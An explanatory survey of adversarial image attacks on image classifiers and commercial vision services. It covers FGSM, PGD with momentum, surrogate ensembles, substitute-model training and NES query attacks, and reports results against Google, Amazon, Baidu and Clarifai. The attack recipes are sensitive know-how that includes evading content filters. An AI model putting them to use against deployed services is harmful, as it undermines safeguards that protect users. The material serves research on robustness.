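# Adversarial images against public image classifiers and commercial vision services: attacks, contests and what they show

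## What is an adversarial image, and what does an attacker see of a public vision service?

An adversarial image is an ordinary picture that someone has altered so that an image classifier, a program that assigns labels to pictures, gets the content wrong while people still recognise it. Researchers first studied such images on models in their own laboratories. They also matter in practice because companies such as Amazon, Google and Microsoft now sell access to vision services, which are hosted models that take an uploaded image and return labels, scores or a description. AWS (2021), Amazon's cloud-computing arm, says the uses of its service include photo search, placing advertisements and detecting inappropriate content. Anyone whose pictures reach such a service can also send it altered ones.

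The term dates from Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013). In *Intriguing properties of neural networks*, they took photographs that AlexNet, a leading classifier of the time, labelled correctly, and searched for a small change to each that would make AlexNet label it "ostrich". On every network they studied, they found a working change for every picture they tried. For AlexNet the average change was about 0.0065 on a scale from 0 to 1, which is less than two of the 256 brightness levels in an ordinary image file. They magnified the difference tenfold to make it visible in print. Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, gave a much faster method. Their picture of a panda, which GoogLeNet labels "gibbon" after an invisible change, became the field's stock illustration, and surveys such as *Adversarial Attacks and Defenses in Images, Graphs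 and Text* (2019) reprint it.

The definition has changed little since. *Most Convolutional Networks Suffer from Small Adversarial Perturbations* (2026) describes an adversarial example as a natural-looking input, made by a small, well-crafted change to a real one, that causes a wrong output. Requiring a small change is a proxy for requiring that people still see the same thing in the image, such as a panda. Some attackers, discussed below, drop the size requirement.

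A fooling image is different. It is a pattern that means nothing to people but that a model labels with high confidence, so it has no correct label. Classifiers also mislabel unaltered pictures. Ilyas, Engstrom and colleagues (2018), in *Black-box Adversarial Attacks with Limited Queries and Information*, attacked a network called Inception V3, whose first label is correct for 78% of photographs from ImageNet, the collection behind most academic tests. It therefore gets more than one in five wrong without any attack. A fair test starts with pictures the model labels correctly, as the 2013 work did. Otherwise, the model's existing errors are counted as successful attacks.

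An adversarial image contains changes designed to fool a classifier, which can reduce accuracy far more than random noise does. Szegedy and colleagues added so much random noise to handwritten digits that people could hardly read them, and the classifier still got 51% right. Designed changes about one sixteenth as strong reduced accuracy to zero.

### Measuring the change

An image file stores each pixel as whole numbers from 0 to 255, usually one each for red, green and blue. The perturbation is the difference between the altered image and the original, value by value. An example with four grey pixels, which have one value each, shows how researchers measure it.

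| | Pixel 1 | Pixel 2 | Pixel 3 | Pixel 4 | L∞ | L2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 120 | 121 | 200 | 252 | | |
| Version A | 136 | 105 | 216 | 255 | 16 | 27.9 |
| Version B | 140 | 121 | 200 | 252 | 20 | 20 |

The L∞ norm is the largest change to any single value. The L2 norm is the square root of the summed squared changes, which for version A is √(16² + 16² + 16² + 3²) ≈ 27.9. The fourth pixel of version A rises by only 3 because values cannot exceed 255; attack programs cut off anything outside the range, as *Adversarial Examples in Modern Machine Learning* (2019) explains. Version A, which changes every pixel a little, is the smaller change by L∞, but version B, which changes only one pixel, is smaller by L2. Neither norm measures whether a person would notice the change.

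The perturbation budget, written ε, is the largest change a test allows. Under an L∞ budget of 16/255, every value may change by up to 16 steps, so version A passes and version B does not. L2 budgets are harder to compare because the L2 norm grows with the size of the image. If every value in a colour image of 299 by 299 pixels changes by 16, the L∞ norm is 16, but the L2 norm is about 8,300. Szegedy and colleagues avoided this problem by dividing the sum of the squared changes by the number of values before taking the square root.

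Budgets vary a good deal in the early papers. The panda example used an ε of 0.007, which corresponds to one step on the 0 to 255 scale after GoogLeNet's conversion of the pixel values. Ilyas and colleagues allowed 0.05, or about 13 steps. On handwritten digits, Goodfellow and colleagues used up to 0.25, about 64 steps, and argued that people can still read the results easily because each pixel is in effect either ink or no ink. The same change would be obvious in a photograph of a face, so an ε is informative only if the kind of picture is also known.

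Researchers pose the attacker's task in two ways. Szegedy and colleagues fixed a wrong label l and looked for the smallest perturbation r, measured by L2, for which the classifier f gives f(x + r) = l, so the result is a distance. Ilyas and colleagues fixed a limit ε on the perturbation and looked for any image x′ with ‖x′ − x‖∞ < ε that the classifier puts in a chosen wrong category. This version yields an attack success rate, the share of altered images that produce the intended error, which most later tests report. An unrestricted attack has no limit on pixel change, provided that people still agree on the image's content.

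### One upload, step by step

Suppose someone uploads a phone photograph of a tabby cat. The service first decodes the file into a grid of numbers. Amazon's labelling function accepts JPEG and PNG files, according to AWS's *DetectLabels* documentation, and turns a JPEG upright if the camera has recorded its orientation in the file. Google accepts more formats, according to Google Cloud's *Supported image formats and dimensions*, including animated GIFs, of which it uses only the first frame. Its files may not exceed 20 MB. JPEG compression discards some detail, so an attacker who saves an altered image in that format may lose part of a finely tuned change before uploading it.

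The next step is resizing. Classifiers commonly work at a fixed input size, much smaller than a phone photograph, and providers often don't disclose how they convert an upload to that size. Google Cloud recommends at least 640 by 480 pixels for labelling and describes one automatic resize, for text recognition on pictures above 75 million pixels, but gives no input size for the labelling model. Providers of multimodal models (language models that also take images as input) tend to disclose more, since they charge by image size. In an example published by Anthropic, its system shrinks a scanned page of 1075 by 1520 pixels to 924 by 1307, then pads the lower edge to bring the height to 1316. OpenAI divides an image into small square patches and rejects any image with more than 30,000. In the example from OpenAI's *Image input token and cost calculator*, a picture of 6000 by 6000 pixels comes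 to 35,344 patches for the model GPT-5.6 at original detail, and to 2,500 at the "high" setting, which resizes it first. An attacker's change must still work after this processing, and resizing can itself cause errors.

The model then computes scores for the labels in its vocabulary. Customers have little control over which model is used. Google lets them choose between "builtin/stable" and "builtin/latest". Amazon sends a version number with each reply, so customers can tell when the model has changed. Model changes make experiments harder to repeat, because an image that worked in spring may be classified by a different model in autumn.

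Commercial vision services use vocabularies of thousands of labels. AWS has let customers download Amazon's complete list since July 2021. In 2018, Ilyas and colleagues described Google's service as opaque, with several thousand categories and no published list. An attacker who wants a particular wrong label from such a service can be sure the label exists only by finding an image that produces it.

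Finally, the service trims the list of labels and returns it. Amazon drops labels that score below 55% unless the caller sets another threshold, from 0 to 100, and returns at most 1,000 labels. Google returns ten labels unless the caller asks for a different number. An attacker can set Amazon's threshold to zero, which can return far more of the model's scores than most users see.

Google Cloud shows this reply for a sample street photograph: Street 0.87, Snapshot 0.85, Town 0.85, Night 0.80, Alley 0.71. The scores add up to about 4.1 rather than 1, so one label's score can rise without lowering another's. Microsoft offers similar tags or a caption written as a complete sentence. Replies in sentences are becoming more common. Microsoft will retire its whole image-analysis service on September 25, 2028, and the replacements it recommends include OpenAI's GPT models, which answer in free text.

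Through all this the attacker never sees the model's architecture, its parameters or the pictures that trained it.

### What the attacker wants and what the attacker knows

An untargeted attack succeeds if the classifier gives any wrong answer, while a targeted attack must produce a specific wrong answer chosen in advance, which is harder. Ilyas and colleagues counted an attack as a success only if the classifier returned the chosen category, not some other wrong one. A 60% success rate for a targeted attack may therefore reflect a stronger method than an 80% rate for an untargeted one.

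An attacker with white-box access has the model's parameters and can calculate exactly how each pixel affects the answer. Without the parameters, the attacker has black-box access and must rely on queries, each of which consists of one image sent to the target and the reply received. Ilyas and colleagues classify black-box access into levels, with a commercial product for each level they added, and their classification is still convenient.

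Researchers often assume the most informative case, in which the attacker receives a score for every category. Among commercial products, Clarifai's filter for indecent pictures came close to this, because it had only two categories and one score determined both. Other services, such as Google's, return scores for only the top few categories. If the label the attacker wants is not among them, the attacker cannot tell from the reply whether the last change to the image helped. Products that return labels without scores reveal even less. With Google Photos, which tags users' pictures, the attacker learns that a label is present and where it ranks, but not how close it came to dropping out.

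At the lowest level of access, the attacker sends no queries before the real attempt. The attacker must then make the image on a surrogate model, one they can inspect, and hope it transfers, meaning that it also succeeds against the target model. Transfer does happen, but the rate varies widely. When Szegedy and colleagues tested altered digits made for one classifier on others, the error rates ranged from 2% to 87%, depending on the pair.

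A service can also limit the number of queries at any grade of access, and that limit may simply be the price. Clarifai charged upwards of $2.40 per thousand queries after the first 2,500, so Ilyas and colleagues estimated that an attack with a million queries would cost $2,400. That would deter a prankster, but it is a small sum for someone making money from fraud.

### When is a label wrong?

In an academic test, each picture has one correct label from a closed list. ImageNet's usual list has 1,000 categories, with "tabby" and "Persian cat" as separate entries, so a classifier that answers "Persian cat" for the tabby is wrong. A vision service can return several correct labels for the same picture, so there is no single right answer to check against. All five of Google's labels for the street photograph are correct. Amazon's documentation gives the example of a tulip labelled "flower",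 "plant" and "tulip", each with a confidence of 99.0562.

In an invented example, the service returns Cat 0.97, Tabby 0.93 and Whiskers 0.90 for the tabby. After an attack, it returns Cat 0.95, Persian cat 0.91 and Whiskers 0.88. Whether the attack worked depends on the success rule the experimenter wrote down beforehand.

| Rule for success | Did the attack succeed? |
|---|---|
| The first label changes | No, it is still "Cat" |
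| The label "Tabby" disappears | Yes |
| The chosen false label, "Persian cat", appears anywhere | Yes |
| No correct label remains | No |

All four rules are defensible, so two studies of the same service could report success rates of 0% and 100% for identical images. Success rates from different studies can't be compared without checking what each study counted as a success.

The sensible rule depends on what the customer does with the labels. For a photo library in which people search for "cat", nothing has gone wrong. But a swap of breeds would spoil a search for "Golden Retriever", an example AWS gives. To get past a filter for forbidden content, an attacker only has to make the relevant label disappear, without putting a false one in its place. If that label's score falls from 56% to 54%, Amazon's default reply leaves it out.

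A hierarchy of labels helps an experimenter somewhat in separating near misses, where the parent label is still right, from gross errors. Amazon returns the parents of each label, so "car" comes with "vehicle" and "transportation". Microsoft's *Image tagging* documentation states that its tags have no such hierarchy, so the experimenter has to judge each tag individually.

The success of a targeted attack is easier to judge when the target is far from the truth, since "ostrich" is clearly wrong for a cat. It can still be disputed, because a service may return "ostrich" in fourth place with "cat" still in first. When a service returns free text, there is no list of labels to check against. If a model describes the tabby as "a fluffy cat asleep on a sofa", a person or another program has to read the sentence and decide whether "fluffy" is a mistake.

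## How is the change to an image computed, and why does it carry over to models the attacker cannot see?

An attacker with white-box access can compute an adversarial image with the same mathematics that trained the model. Training uses a loss function J, which measures how wrong the model's answer is. For classifiers, the loss is usually the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gives the correct label. If the correct label is "tabby" and the model gives it a probability of 0.9, the loss is about 0.1; at a probability of 0.1, it is about 2.3. Training adjusts the model's parameters to lower the loss, while an attacker keeps the parameters fixed and adjusts the image's pixels to raise it.

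For a picture x with the correct label y, Dong, Liao and colleagues (2017), in *Boosting Adversarial Attacks with Momentum*, state the untargeted task like this:

maximise J(x′, y), subject to ‖x′ − x‖∞ ≤ ε

In a targeted attack, the attacker instead minimises J(x′, y\*), where y\* is the wrong label they want. Searching for the smallest change that works, as Szegedy and colleagues did, is slow, and the result is fragile. *Adversarial Attacks and Defences Competition* (Kurakin, Goodfellow and colleagues, 2018) reports that rounding each pixel to one of the 256 levels of an ordinary image file can sometimes undo it. Attackers who want an image to keep fooling the classifier after upload therefore usually set a maximum size for the change and use all of it.

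Nobody can solve the maximisation exactly for a large network, so attackers follow the gradient, written ∇ₓJ. The gradient has one number for each input value, giving the rate at which the loss rises as that value rises. Backpropagation, which training programs use to adjust parameters, computes all of these numbers in one backward pass through the network.

### One step

The fast gradient sign method (FGSM) of Goodfellow and colleagues treats the loss as a straight-line function of the pixels in the neighbourhood of the picture. If the gradient at input i is gᵢ and the attacker changes that input by rᵢ, the loss then rises by the sum of all the products gᵢrᵢ. The budget lets each rᵢ lie anywhere between −ε and +ε, independently of the others. Each product is largest when the attacker uses the full ε and gives it the same sign as gᵢ, which leads to the formula

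x′ = x + ε · sign(∇ₓJ(x, y))

The sign function discards the size of each gradient value. An L∞ budget limits only the largest change, so the attacker can change each pixel value by the full amount, however small its gradient. Every change counts toward an L2 budget, so there the attacker changes each pixel value in proportion to its gradient.

For a linear classifier, the formula gives the exact worst case. Goodfellow and colleagues tried it on a linear model that told handwritten 3s from 7s with an error rate of 1.6%. Changing each pixel by up to 0.25 on a scale from 0 to 1 raised the error rate to 99%.

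A worked example shows how changes this small can add up. Suppose a classifier computes a score as a weighted sum of its inputs. A colour picture of 224 by 224 pixels has 224 × 224 × 3 = 150,528 inputs. Let the weights have an average absolute value of 0.001, and let the attacker move each input by 4/255. If every change has the sign that lowers the score, the score falls by

150,528 × 0.001 × 4/255 ≈ 2.36

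If the attacker picks the signs at random, most of the contributions cancel. The typical movement is then only √150,528 × 0.001 × 4/255 ≈ 0.006, which is smaller by a factor of √150,528, or about 388. (The random figure assumes weights of equal size. Unequal weights make it somewhat larger.)

Suppose the score is the log-odds of "cat" in a two-label classifier that starts out 90% sure of that label. The aligned change lowers the score by 2.36, which reduces the classifier's confidence to about 46%, so the label flips. The random change has the same L∞ and L2 norms but lowers the original 90% by only about 0.05 percentage points.

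Goodfellow and colleagues argued that image classifiers behave almost linearly. Designers prefer components that behave this way because networks built from them are easier to train. When Goodfellow and colleagues moved an image of a digit steadily along the gradient-sign direction, the network's scores followed nearly straight line segments, and the network misclassified the image over a wide range of ε.

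### Several steps, and momentum

The straight-line assumption gets worse as the budget grows. On Inception v3, the network that Ilyas and colleagues attacked, a single step with a budget of 16/255 fooled the model on only 72.3% of pictures in the tests by Dong and colleagues. The remedy is to take small steps and recompute the gradient after each one. Starting from x₀ = x, the iterative form is

xₜ₊₁ = Clip{xₜ + α · sign(∇ₓJ(xₜ, y))}

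Here α is the step size, and Clip keeps each value within ε of the original. Dong and colleagues used a step size of 1.6 for ten steps with a budget of 16. For a targeted attack, the plus sign becomes a minus and y\* replaces y. A common variant, projected gradient descent (PGD), starts from a random point within the budget, as Kurakin and colleagues explain.

Ten steps fooled Inception v3 on every picture. But the resulting images fooled networks that the attack had not used less often than the one-step images did, and adding more steps lowered the rate further. Dong and colleagues compare this to overfitting, in which a model fits its training data too closely and does poorly on new data. Repeated steps exploit peculiarities of the surrogate model that other models don't share.

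Their own method, which won both attack tracks of a 2017 contest, adds momentum, a device borrowed from the training of networks. The attacker keeps a running sum g of past gradients, starting from zero, and follows the sign of the sum:

gₜ₊₁ = μ · gₜ + ∇ₓJ(xₜ, y) / ‖∇ₓJ(xₜ, y)‖₁

xₜ₊₁ = xₜ + α · sign(gₜ₊₁)

The method divides each gradient by the sum of its absolute values, because gradients vary a good deal in size from step to step and one large gradient could otherwise dominate the running sum. The decay factor μ sets how much of the running sum carries over to the next step. With μ = 0 the method is the plain iterative one, and with μ = 1 all past gradients count equally. Transfer was best at around μ = 1.

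An invented example for a single input shows the effect, with four steps of 4, μ = 1 and scaled gradients in arbitrary units.

| Step | Scaled gradient | Plain iterative move | Running sum | Momentum move |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | +3 | +4 | 3 | +4 |
| 2 | −1 | −4 | 2 | +4 |
| 3 | +2 | +4 | 4 | +4 |
| 4 | −1 | −4 | 3 | +4 |
| Total | | 0 | | +16 |

The plain method ends where it began, while momentum uses the whole budget in the overall direction of the gradients. Dong and colleagues measured how similar successive changes were and found that momentum kept the direction steadier. They also noted that steadier directions produce perturbations with a larger L2 norm, which might itself help transfer, a possibility that matters for commercial services.

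They made untargeted adversarial images on Inception v3, with a perturbation budget of 16/255, from 1,000 photographs that every network in the test classified correctly. The attack success rates were as follows.

| Method | Inception v3 (surrogate) | Inception v4 | Inception-ResNet v2 | ResNet-152 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One step | 72.3% | 28.2% | 26.2% | 25.3% |
| Ten steps | 100% | 22.8% | 19.9% | 16.2% |
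| Ten steps with momentum | 100% | 48.8% | 48.0% | 35.6% |

Adding momentum to the plain iterative method roughly doubled its transfer. Researchers still build on this technique. *Optimizing the Adversarial Perturbation with a Momentum-based Adaptive Matrix* (2025) says momentum improves transfer by steadying the direction of the steps.

### Why an image made on one model fools another

None of these formulas uses the target model, so they don't explain why the images also work against it. Goodfellow and colleagues proposed an explanation based on the linear example. The direction of the change matters more than the exact point it reaches, and any direction that roughly matches the target's gradient will work. Models that learn the same task from similar data end up with similar weights, so they share such directions. To check this, the researchers made adversarial digits on a deep network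 and tested them on a simple linear classifier. When both models were wrong, they gave the same wrong answer 84.6% of the time. A strongly non-linear classifier agreed with the deep network in only 54.3% of such cases.

This account fits large networks for photographs less well. In *Delving into Transferable Adversarial Examples and Black-box Attacks*, Liu, Chen and colleagues (2016) compared five networks trained on ImageNet and found that the networks' gradients were nearly at right angles to each other. But their decision boundaries, the surfaces where the answer changes from one label to another, lined up well. Liu and colleagues think this alignment partly explains transfer.

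Two models' weights can be "practically at right angles" in 150,528 dimensions and still overlap enough to be useful to an attacker. If a second model in the linear example has weights of the same size, and their signs match the first model's at 55% of the inputs, the two sets of weights are about 84 degrees apart. A change aligned with the first model then moves the second model's score by 55% minus 45%, or a tenth, of 2.36. This is about 0.24, still 39 times the effect of random signs. To move the second model's score by the full 2.36, the attacker would need a change of 40/255 instead of 4/255. Real networks are more complicated, but experimental results fit this arithmetic. Dong and colleagues found that transfer to another network rose roughly in line with the budget between 1 and 40 steps. Liu and colleagues could fool a surrogate with changes averaging under 2 steps per value (by root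 mean square), but those images transferred poorly. Images with changes of about 23 steps, more than a budget of 16/255 allows, transferred well. Networks that the attack had not used classified only 5% to 39% of them correctly.

Another explanation, proposed by Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features* (2019), is that photographs contain faint patterns that predict the label well but that people don't notice. The researchers called these patterns non-robust features, because a small change can reverse them. In their main experiment, they altered pictures so that a network assigned them to a different class, relabelled each picture with that class, and trained a new network on the result. Nearly all the labels looked wrong to a person. The new network still classified ordinary photographs far better than chance, so the alterations must have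 contained information useful for classification. If different models learn the same patterns from similar data, a change that reverses the patterns will affect all of them.

These explanations are compatible, and each implies that transfer will weaken as the target's training data becomes less like the surrogate's. Academic researchers rarely test this. *Can Targeted Adversarial Examples Transfer When the Source and Target Models Have No Label Space Overlap* points out that most of their experiments use a surrogate and a target trained on the same dataset, and that their estimates of transfer are probably too optimistic for real settings.

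Targeted images transfer much less often than untargeted ones. An untargeted image succeeds if it crosses any boundary around the correct label, and there are usually several similar labels nearby, such as another breed of cat. A targeted image has to land in the region for one chosen label, on a model whose boundaries the attacker doesn't know. Sharma, Le and Alzantot (2018), in *CAAD 2018*, describe the difficulty in terms of gradients: many directions lead away from the correct label, but the direction towards the chosen label has to be the same in the surrogate and target models.

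Liu and colleagues found that targeted images made on a single network by existing methods almost never produced the chosen label on another. Dong and colleagues used six networks at once and tripled the budget to 48/255. Nearly all their targeted images worked on those six, but only 11% to 18% worked on a seventh, ordinarily trained network. The rate was below 1% when the seventh network had been trained on adversarial images with their correct labels (adversarial training).

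### Using many models, or many versions of one picture

Dong and colleagues compare an attack to training a network. The image corresponds to the network's parameters, the surrogates to the training data, and transfer to performance on new data. An image made on one surrogate generalises badly, just as a network trained on too few examples does. The obvious remedy is to try to fool several surrogates at once, a group known as an ensemble.

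For K surrogates, Dong and colleagues average the logits, the raw scores that a network computes before converting them to probabilities:

l(x) = w₁l₁(x) + w₂l₂(x) + … + w_K l_K(x), where the weights w add up to 1

They then compute the loss from the averaged logits and follow its gradient as before. Averaging the probabilities or the losses also worked, but averaging the logits worked better against every held-out network they tried.

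Momentum images made on any one of three Inception-type networks fooled ResNet-152 between 35.6% and 50.6% of the time, while images made on all three fooled it 69.6% of the time. When Inception v3 was the hidden target, images made on the other three networks fooled it 87.9% of the time. Much of this is probably due to how similar the networks were, since all four were trained on ImageNet. But *Beyond ImageNet Attack* (2022) tested ImageNet surrogates against classifiers trained on other collections, including birds, cars and aircraft, and found that ensembles helped there too.

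Liu and colleagues had introduced ensembles a year before Dong and colleagues, mainly to make targeted images transfer. The survey *Adversarial Examples* (2017) gives their objective as

minimise −log(α₁J₁(x′, l′) + … + α_kJ_k(x′, l′)) + λ‖x′ − x‖

In this formula, Jᵢ(x′, l′) is the probability that network i assigns to the chosen label l′, the α are weights that add up to 1, and λ sets how much the size of the change counts. A large share of the images made this way produced the chosen label on other networks, which no earlier method had achieved.

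Good surrogates are limited in number, and each one takes up memory. Sharma and colleagues would have preferred to sample a new model at every step but judged this infeasible, so they altered the image at random instead, the approach of *Improving Transferability of Adversarial Examples with Input Diversity* (2018). Before computing each gradient, the program resizes the current image by a random amount and places it at a random position within blank borders. The only change to the formulas above is that ∇ₓJ(T(xₜ), y) replaces ∇ₓJ(xₜ, y), where T is the random transformation. These gradients don't consistently reinforce a pattern that works only when every pixel is in exactly the right place, so it fades, while patterns that survive resizing accumulate.

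Translation similarly averages the gradients from copies of the picture shifted by a few pixels, so that the change doesn't depend on exact alignment with the surrogate's internal grid. Another method uses copies at different brightness scales. According to the survey *Advances in adversarial attacks and defenses in computer vision* (2021), this works because a model combined with a transformation that leaves its loss unchanged acts as an additional model, so the attacker can use one surrogate in place of several.

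These techniques should also help against vision services, because an image that works at many sizes is more likely to still work after the service resizes it.

### The first attacks on hosted models

In 2016, researchers attacked commercial systems by transfer in two different ways. In *Practical Black-Box Attacks against Machine Learning*, Papernot, Jha and colleagues (2016) used the target's answers to train a surrogate, which they called a substitute. They assumed the attacker sees only the top label for each query, has no large collection of labelled pictures and doesn't know the target's architecture. The procedure has five steps.

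1. The attacker collects a few pictures of the right kind, such as ten of each handwritten digit.
2. They choose an architecture that suits the task. Its exact type and size turned out to matter little.
3. They send the pictures to the target and record the labels.
4. They train the substitute on these pairs.
5. They make a new picture from each old one and return to step 3.

Step 5 is what keeps the number of queries manageable. Random noise didn't work, because the substitute learned nothing useful from it. Papernot and colleagues instead moved each picture a short distance λ in the direction in which the substitute's score for the recorded label changes fastest:

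new picture = x + λ · sign(gradient of the substitute's score for that label)

The formula resembles the fast gradient sign method, but the attacker uses it here to choose informative queries. The target's answers show where its decision boundaries lie, which matters more for this attack than making the substitute accurate. Each round doubles the set of pictures, so 100 become 800 after three rounds. The attacker then makes adversarial images using the substitute and sends them to the target.

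A network hosted by MetaMind, an online deep-learning service, misclassified 84.24% of these images. For models hosted by Amazon and Google, the rates were 96.19% and 88.94%. *Transferability in Machine Learning* (2016), a companion paper, states that labels for 800 inputs were enough in both cases.

These figures don't measure the safety of a vision service as section 1 defined it. Papernot and colleagues uploaded training data to the three companies, which automatically trained models on it. The researchers then attacked those models through their own accounts. The tasks were small, such as recognising ten digits. Ilyas and colleagues point out that Google's Prediction API, which Papernot and colleagues attacked, learned from the customer's own data, whereas Cloud Vision comes already trained on large amounts of Google's data. Copying a classifier with thousands of labels from its answers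 would take far more queries than copying one with ten. Later attackers have more often combined ready-made surrogates with queries.

Liu and colleagues attacked Clarifai.com, an already trained service, without knowing its model, training data or list of labels. They made images on an ensemble of ImageNet networks and uploaded them, without first querying the service to build a surrogate. Both untargeted and targeted images succeeded. They describe this as the first documented case of either kind against a state-of-the-art online service whose model and training data the attacker did not know. Clarifai's labels differed from ImageNet's, so someone had to judge whether the service's answer was close enough to the attacker's chosen label to count as a targeted success. The experiment showed that adversarial images could transfer to a commercial service, but measuring the success rate reliably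 required a larger test.

### Four services at scale

Mao, Fu and colleagues (2022), in *Transfer Attacks Revisited*, ran such a test on Google Cloud Vision, Amazon's Rekognition, Baidu Cloud and Alibaba's Aliyun. They made 36,000 images by altering 200 photographs from ten ImageNet categories in 180 ways each, combining different surrogate architectures and depths, several ways of training the surrogate and nine attack methods. The budget was 0.1 on a scale from 0 to 1, or about 25 of the 255 steps. They acknowledge that some faint noise was visible at this level and call the experiment a stress test.

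To decide when a service was wrong, they listed the acceptable labels for each category and service by hand from the replies to the original photographs, so "sports" could count as correct for a baseball. They counted an altered image as misclassified if no acceptable label scored above 50% for Google and Amazon, or 10% for Baidu and Alibaba, whose scores run lower. They separately counted how often the surrogate's wrong label appeared in the reply. The averages below are for ResNet surrogates, over all methods.

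| Service | No acceptable label left | Surrogate's wrong label appears |
|---|---|---|
| Google | 23.2% | 10.0% |
| Baidu | 19.3% | 2.9% |
| Amazon | 7.1% | 3.8% |
| Alibaba | 6.4% | 9.7% |

The table is a poor basis for ranking the companies by security because the cut-offs differ, the ten categories are a tiny sample, and Mao and colleagues discourage the comparison. They also did not subtract the errors that the services made on unaltered photographs, so part of every figure in the first column may be unrelated to the attack.

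Mao and colleagues say the averages also reflect an unskilled attacker, because they include weak settings along with strong ones. The fast gradient sign method did about seven percentage points better than PGD. None of the nine methods used momentum, an ensemble of surrogates or random resizing, although all three had existed for years. A competent attacker in 2022 could probably have done better than the averages in the table.

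Some laboratory findings held up. One-step methods again transferred better than iterative ones, as Dong and colleagues had found for attacks without momentum. Methods that look for the smallest possible change again transferred worst. Other findings carried over only partly or not at all.

| Laboratory finding | Result on the four services |
|---|---|
| Targeted images almost never transfer | The surrogate's wrong label appeared for 3% to 10% of images |
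| Simpler surrogates are better | ResNets of 18, 34 and 50 layers did equally well on objects; among VGG networks, the 16-layer one beat both shallower and deeper ones |
| VGG networks make the best surrogates | No architecture was consistently best |
| A larger L∞ budget is what raises transfer | The L2 norm predicted success much better |
| A larger lead in raw score for the wrong label on the surrogate helps | It often made no difference; a larger lead in probability did help |

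Mao and colleagues' result on targeted images is weaker than it looks, because they used a much looser standard for success than Liu and colleagues or Dong and colleagues used for targeted attacks between networks. They counted the surrogate's wrong label as the target even if the attack had not chosen it in advance, and they counted an attack as successful even if the service also returned the correct label. On Alibaba's service, the wrong label appeared more often than the correct label disappeared, so at least a third of these targeted successes must have included both labels.

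Mao and colleagues found that the misclassification rate correlated strongly with the L2 norm of the change (above 0.8) but much less with its L∞ norm (at most 0.41). They then made images without any gradient by moving every value up or down at random by exactly 0.1, which gives the largest L2 norm the budget allows. They drew new patterns until one fooled the surrogate or they had tried 1,000. These images caused errors on 39.1% of attempts at Google, 36.7% at Baidu, 25.4% at Alibaba and 16.5% at Amazon. The average was 29%, compared with about 21% for the fast gradient sign method with ResNet surrogates.

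Going by the linear example, random signs should achieve almost nothing, even at this strength. One possible explanation is that the search selected patterns that had already fooled one network, which favours photographs that are hard to classify. Mao and colleagues found elsewhere in the study that such photographs transfer better. The other explanation is that heavy noise damages a picture enough to cause errors. They did not send the services unselected noise of the same strength, so their results can't separate the two. Until someone makes that comparison, it is unclear how much of the 6% to 23% is due to carefully computed changes.

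Zhao, Zhang and colleagues (2023) have since compared 23 transfer attacks against 11 defences, with Google Cloud Vision among the targets. They criticise earlier comparisons for testing similar attacks under unequal settings, such as different numbers of steps, which can make a new method look better than it is. They also object that most studies judge how visible a change is only by its norm, which is a poor measure of visibility at the larger budgets that transfer requires.

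## How can an attacker work from the service's replies alone?

An attacker who relies on transfer alone learns nothing useful when an image fails. Ilyas and colleagues note that only 18% of the targeted images Liu and colleagues made on their ensemble succeeded against Clarifai. An attacker who can query the target can instead change the picture slightly, compare the new reply with the old one, and use the difference to choose the next change. This requires no copy of the model, though a surrogate can save many queries.

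The number of queries depends mainly on whether the reply includes scores.

### Estimating the gradient from random probes

The obvious way to measure the gradient from the service's replies is to raise one pixel value slightly and query, lower it and query again, then repeat this for every other pixel value. Inception v3 takes colour images of 299 by 299 pixels, so a single gradient would require 2 × 299 × 299 × 3 = 536,406 queries, and an iterative attack needs many gradients.

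Ilyas and colleagues instead changed all the values at once, at random. They used natural evolution strategies (NES), a method for improving a quantity without calculating its gradient. The estimate is

gradient ≈ (1 / σn) · [δ₁F(x + σδ₁) + δ₂F(x + σδ₂) + … + δₙF(x + σδₙ)]

- F is the score for the label the attacker wants, and x is the current image.
- Each δ is a random pattern the size of the image, with a separate draw from a normal distribution for every pixel value.
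- σ sets the strength of the pattern. It was 0.001 in their tests, far too faint to see.
- n is the number of queries per estimate, which was 50.

The formula multiplies each pattern by the score it produced, so patterns that raised the score count more in the sum. Dividing by σ and n turns the sum into an average rate of change.

The patterns come in opposite pairs, δ and −δ, and each pair tells the attacker the slope of the score along that pattern:

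slope = [F(x + σδ) − F(x − σδ)] / 2σ

The estimate is then the average of slope × δ over all pairs. This measures the gradient along a few random directions instead of along every pixel, as Ilyas, Engstrom and colleagues (2017) explain in *Query-efficient Black-box Adversarial Examples*, the first version of the paper. Random patterns of this size are almost at right angles to each other, so each pair adds new information.

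In an invented example, an image has only two values. Its score rises by 3 for each unit added to the first value and falls by 1 for each unit added to the second. The attacker doesn't know these rates.

| Pattern δ | Slope along δ | Slope × δ |
|---|---|---|
| (1.0, 0.5) | 3.0 − 0.5 = 2.5 | (2.50, 1.25) |
| (0.4, −1.2) | 1.2 + 1.2 = 2.4 | (0.96, −2.88) |
| Average | | (1.73, −0.82) |

The first pair alone gives the wrong sign for the second value, but the average gives the correct sign for both. The attack needs only the signs, because it then takes an ordinary PGD step, clipped to the budget.

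With 25 pairs of queries and 268,203 values to estimate, each gradient estimate is very rough. If all the values of the true gradient are the same size, only about 50.4% of the estimated signs are correct. The attack can still work because the errors vary randomly between estimates, while the slight tendency toward the correct signs mostly points the same way and adds up over many steps. Against Inception v3, with a perturbation budget of 0.05, 99.2% of targeted attacks succeeded. The median was 11,550 queries, or 231 estimates of 50 queries each. The paper's first version reports a mean of 24,780, so some images needed far more queries than the median.

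### When the reply omits the label the attacker wants

NES needs a score for the label the attacker wants, but a service that returns a short list of labels for a photograph of skiers gives no score for "dog". Ilyas and colleagues solved this by starting from an image of a dog instead.

1. Start with a photograph of a dog, which the service labels "dog".
2. Move every pixel value toward the picture of the skiers, as far as possible while "dog" stays in the reply.
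3. Use NES to raise the score for "dog" without moving away from the skiers again.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until every value is within the budget of the skiers' picture.

This attack worked for 93.6% of images on Inception v3 when the attacker could see only the top label and its score. It took a median of 49,624 queries, about four times as many as when the attacker could see all the scores.

They then ran it on Google Cloud Vision. The final image looked like the skiers, but the service's top labels were Dog 91% and Dog Like Mammal 87%. The budget was 0.1, twice that of the laboratory tests. The reply still included the correct labels Snow 84%, Winter 67% and Ice 65%, so the attack added a gross error without hiding the rest of the scene. It would fail under the strictest rule in section 1, which allows no correct label to remain. This single picture, with no query count, shows that a targeted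 attack on such a service was possible, but not how often one would work.

The first version also describes an untargeted attack on Google's service, using a picture of a rifle. The attack lowered the highest score among all gun-related labels, so replacing "firearm" with "weapon" would not have counted as a success.

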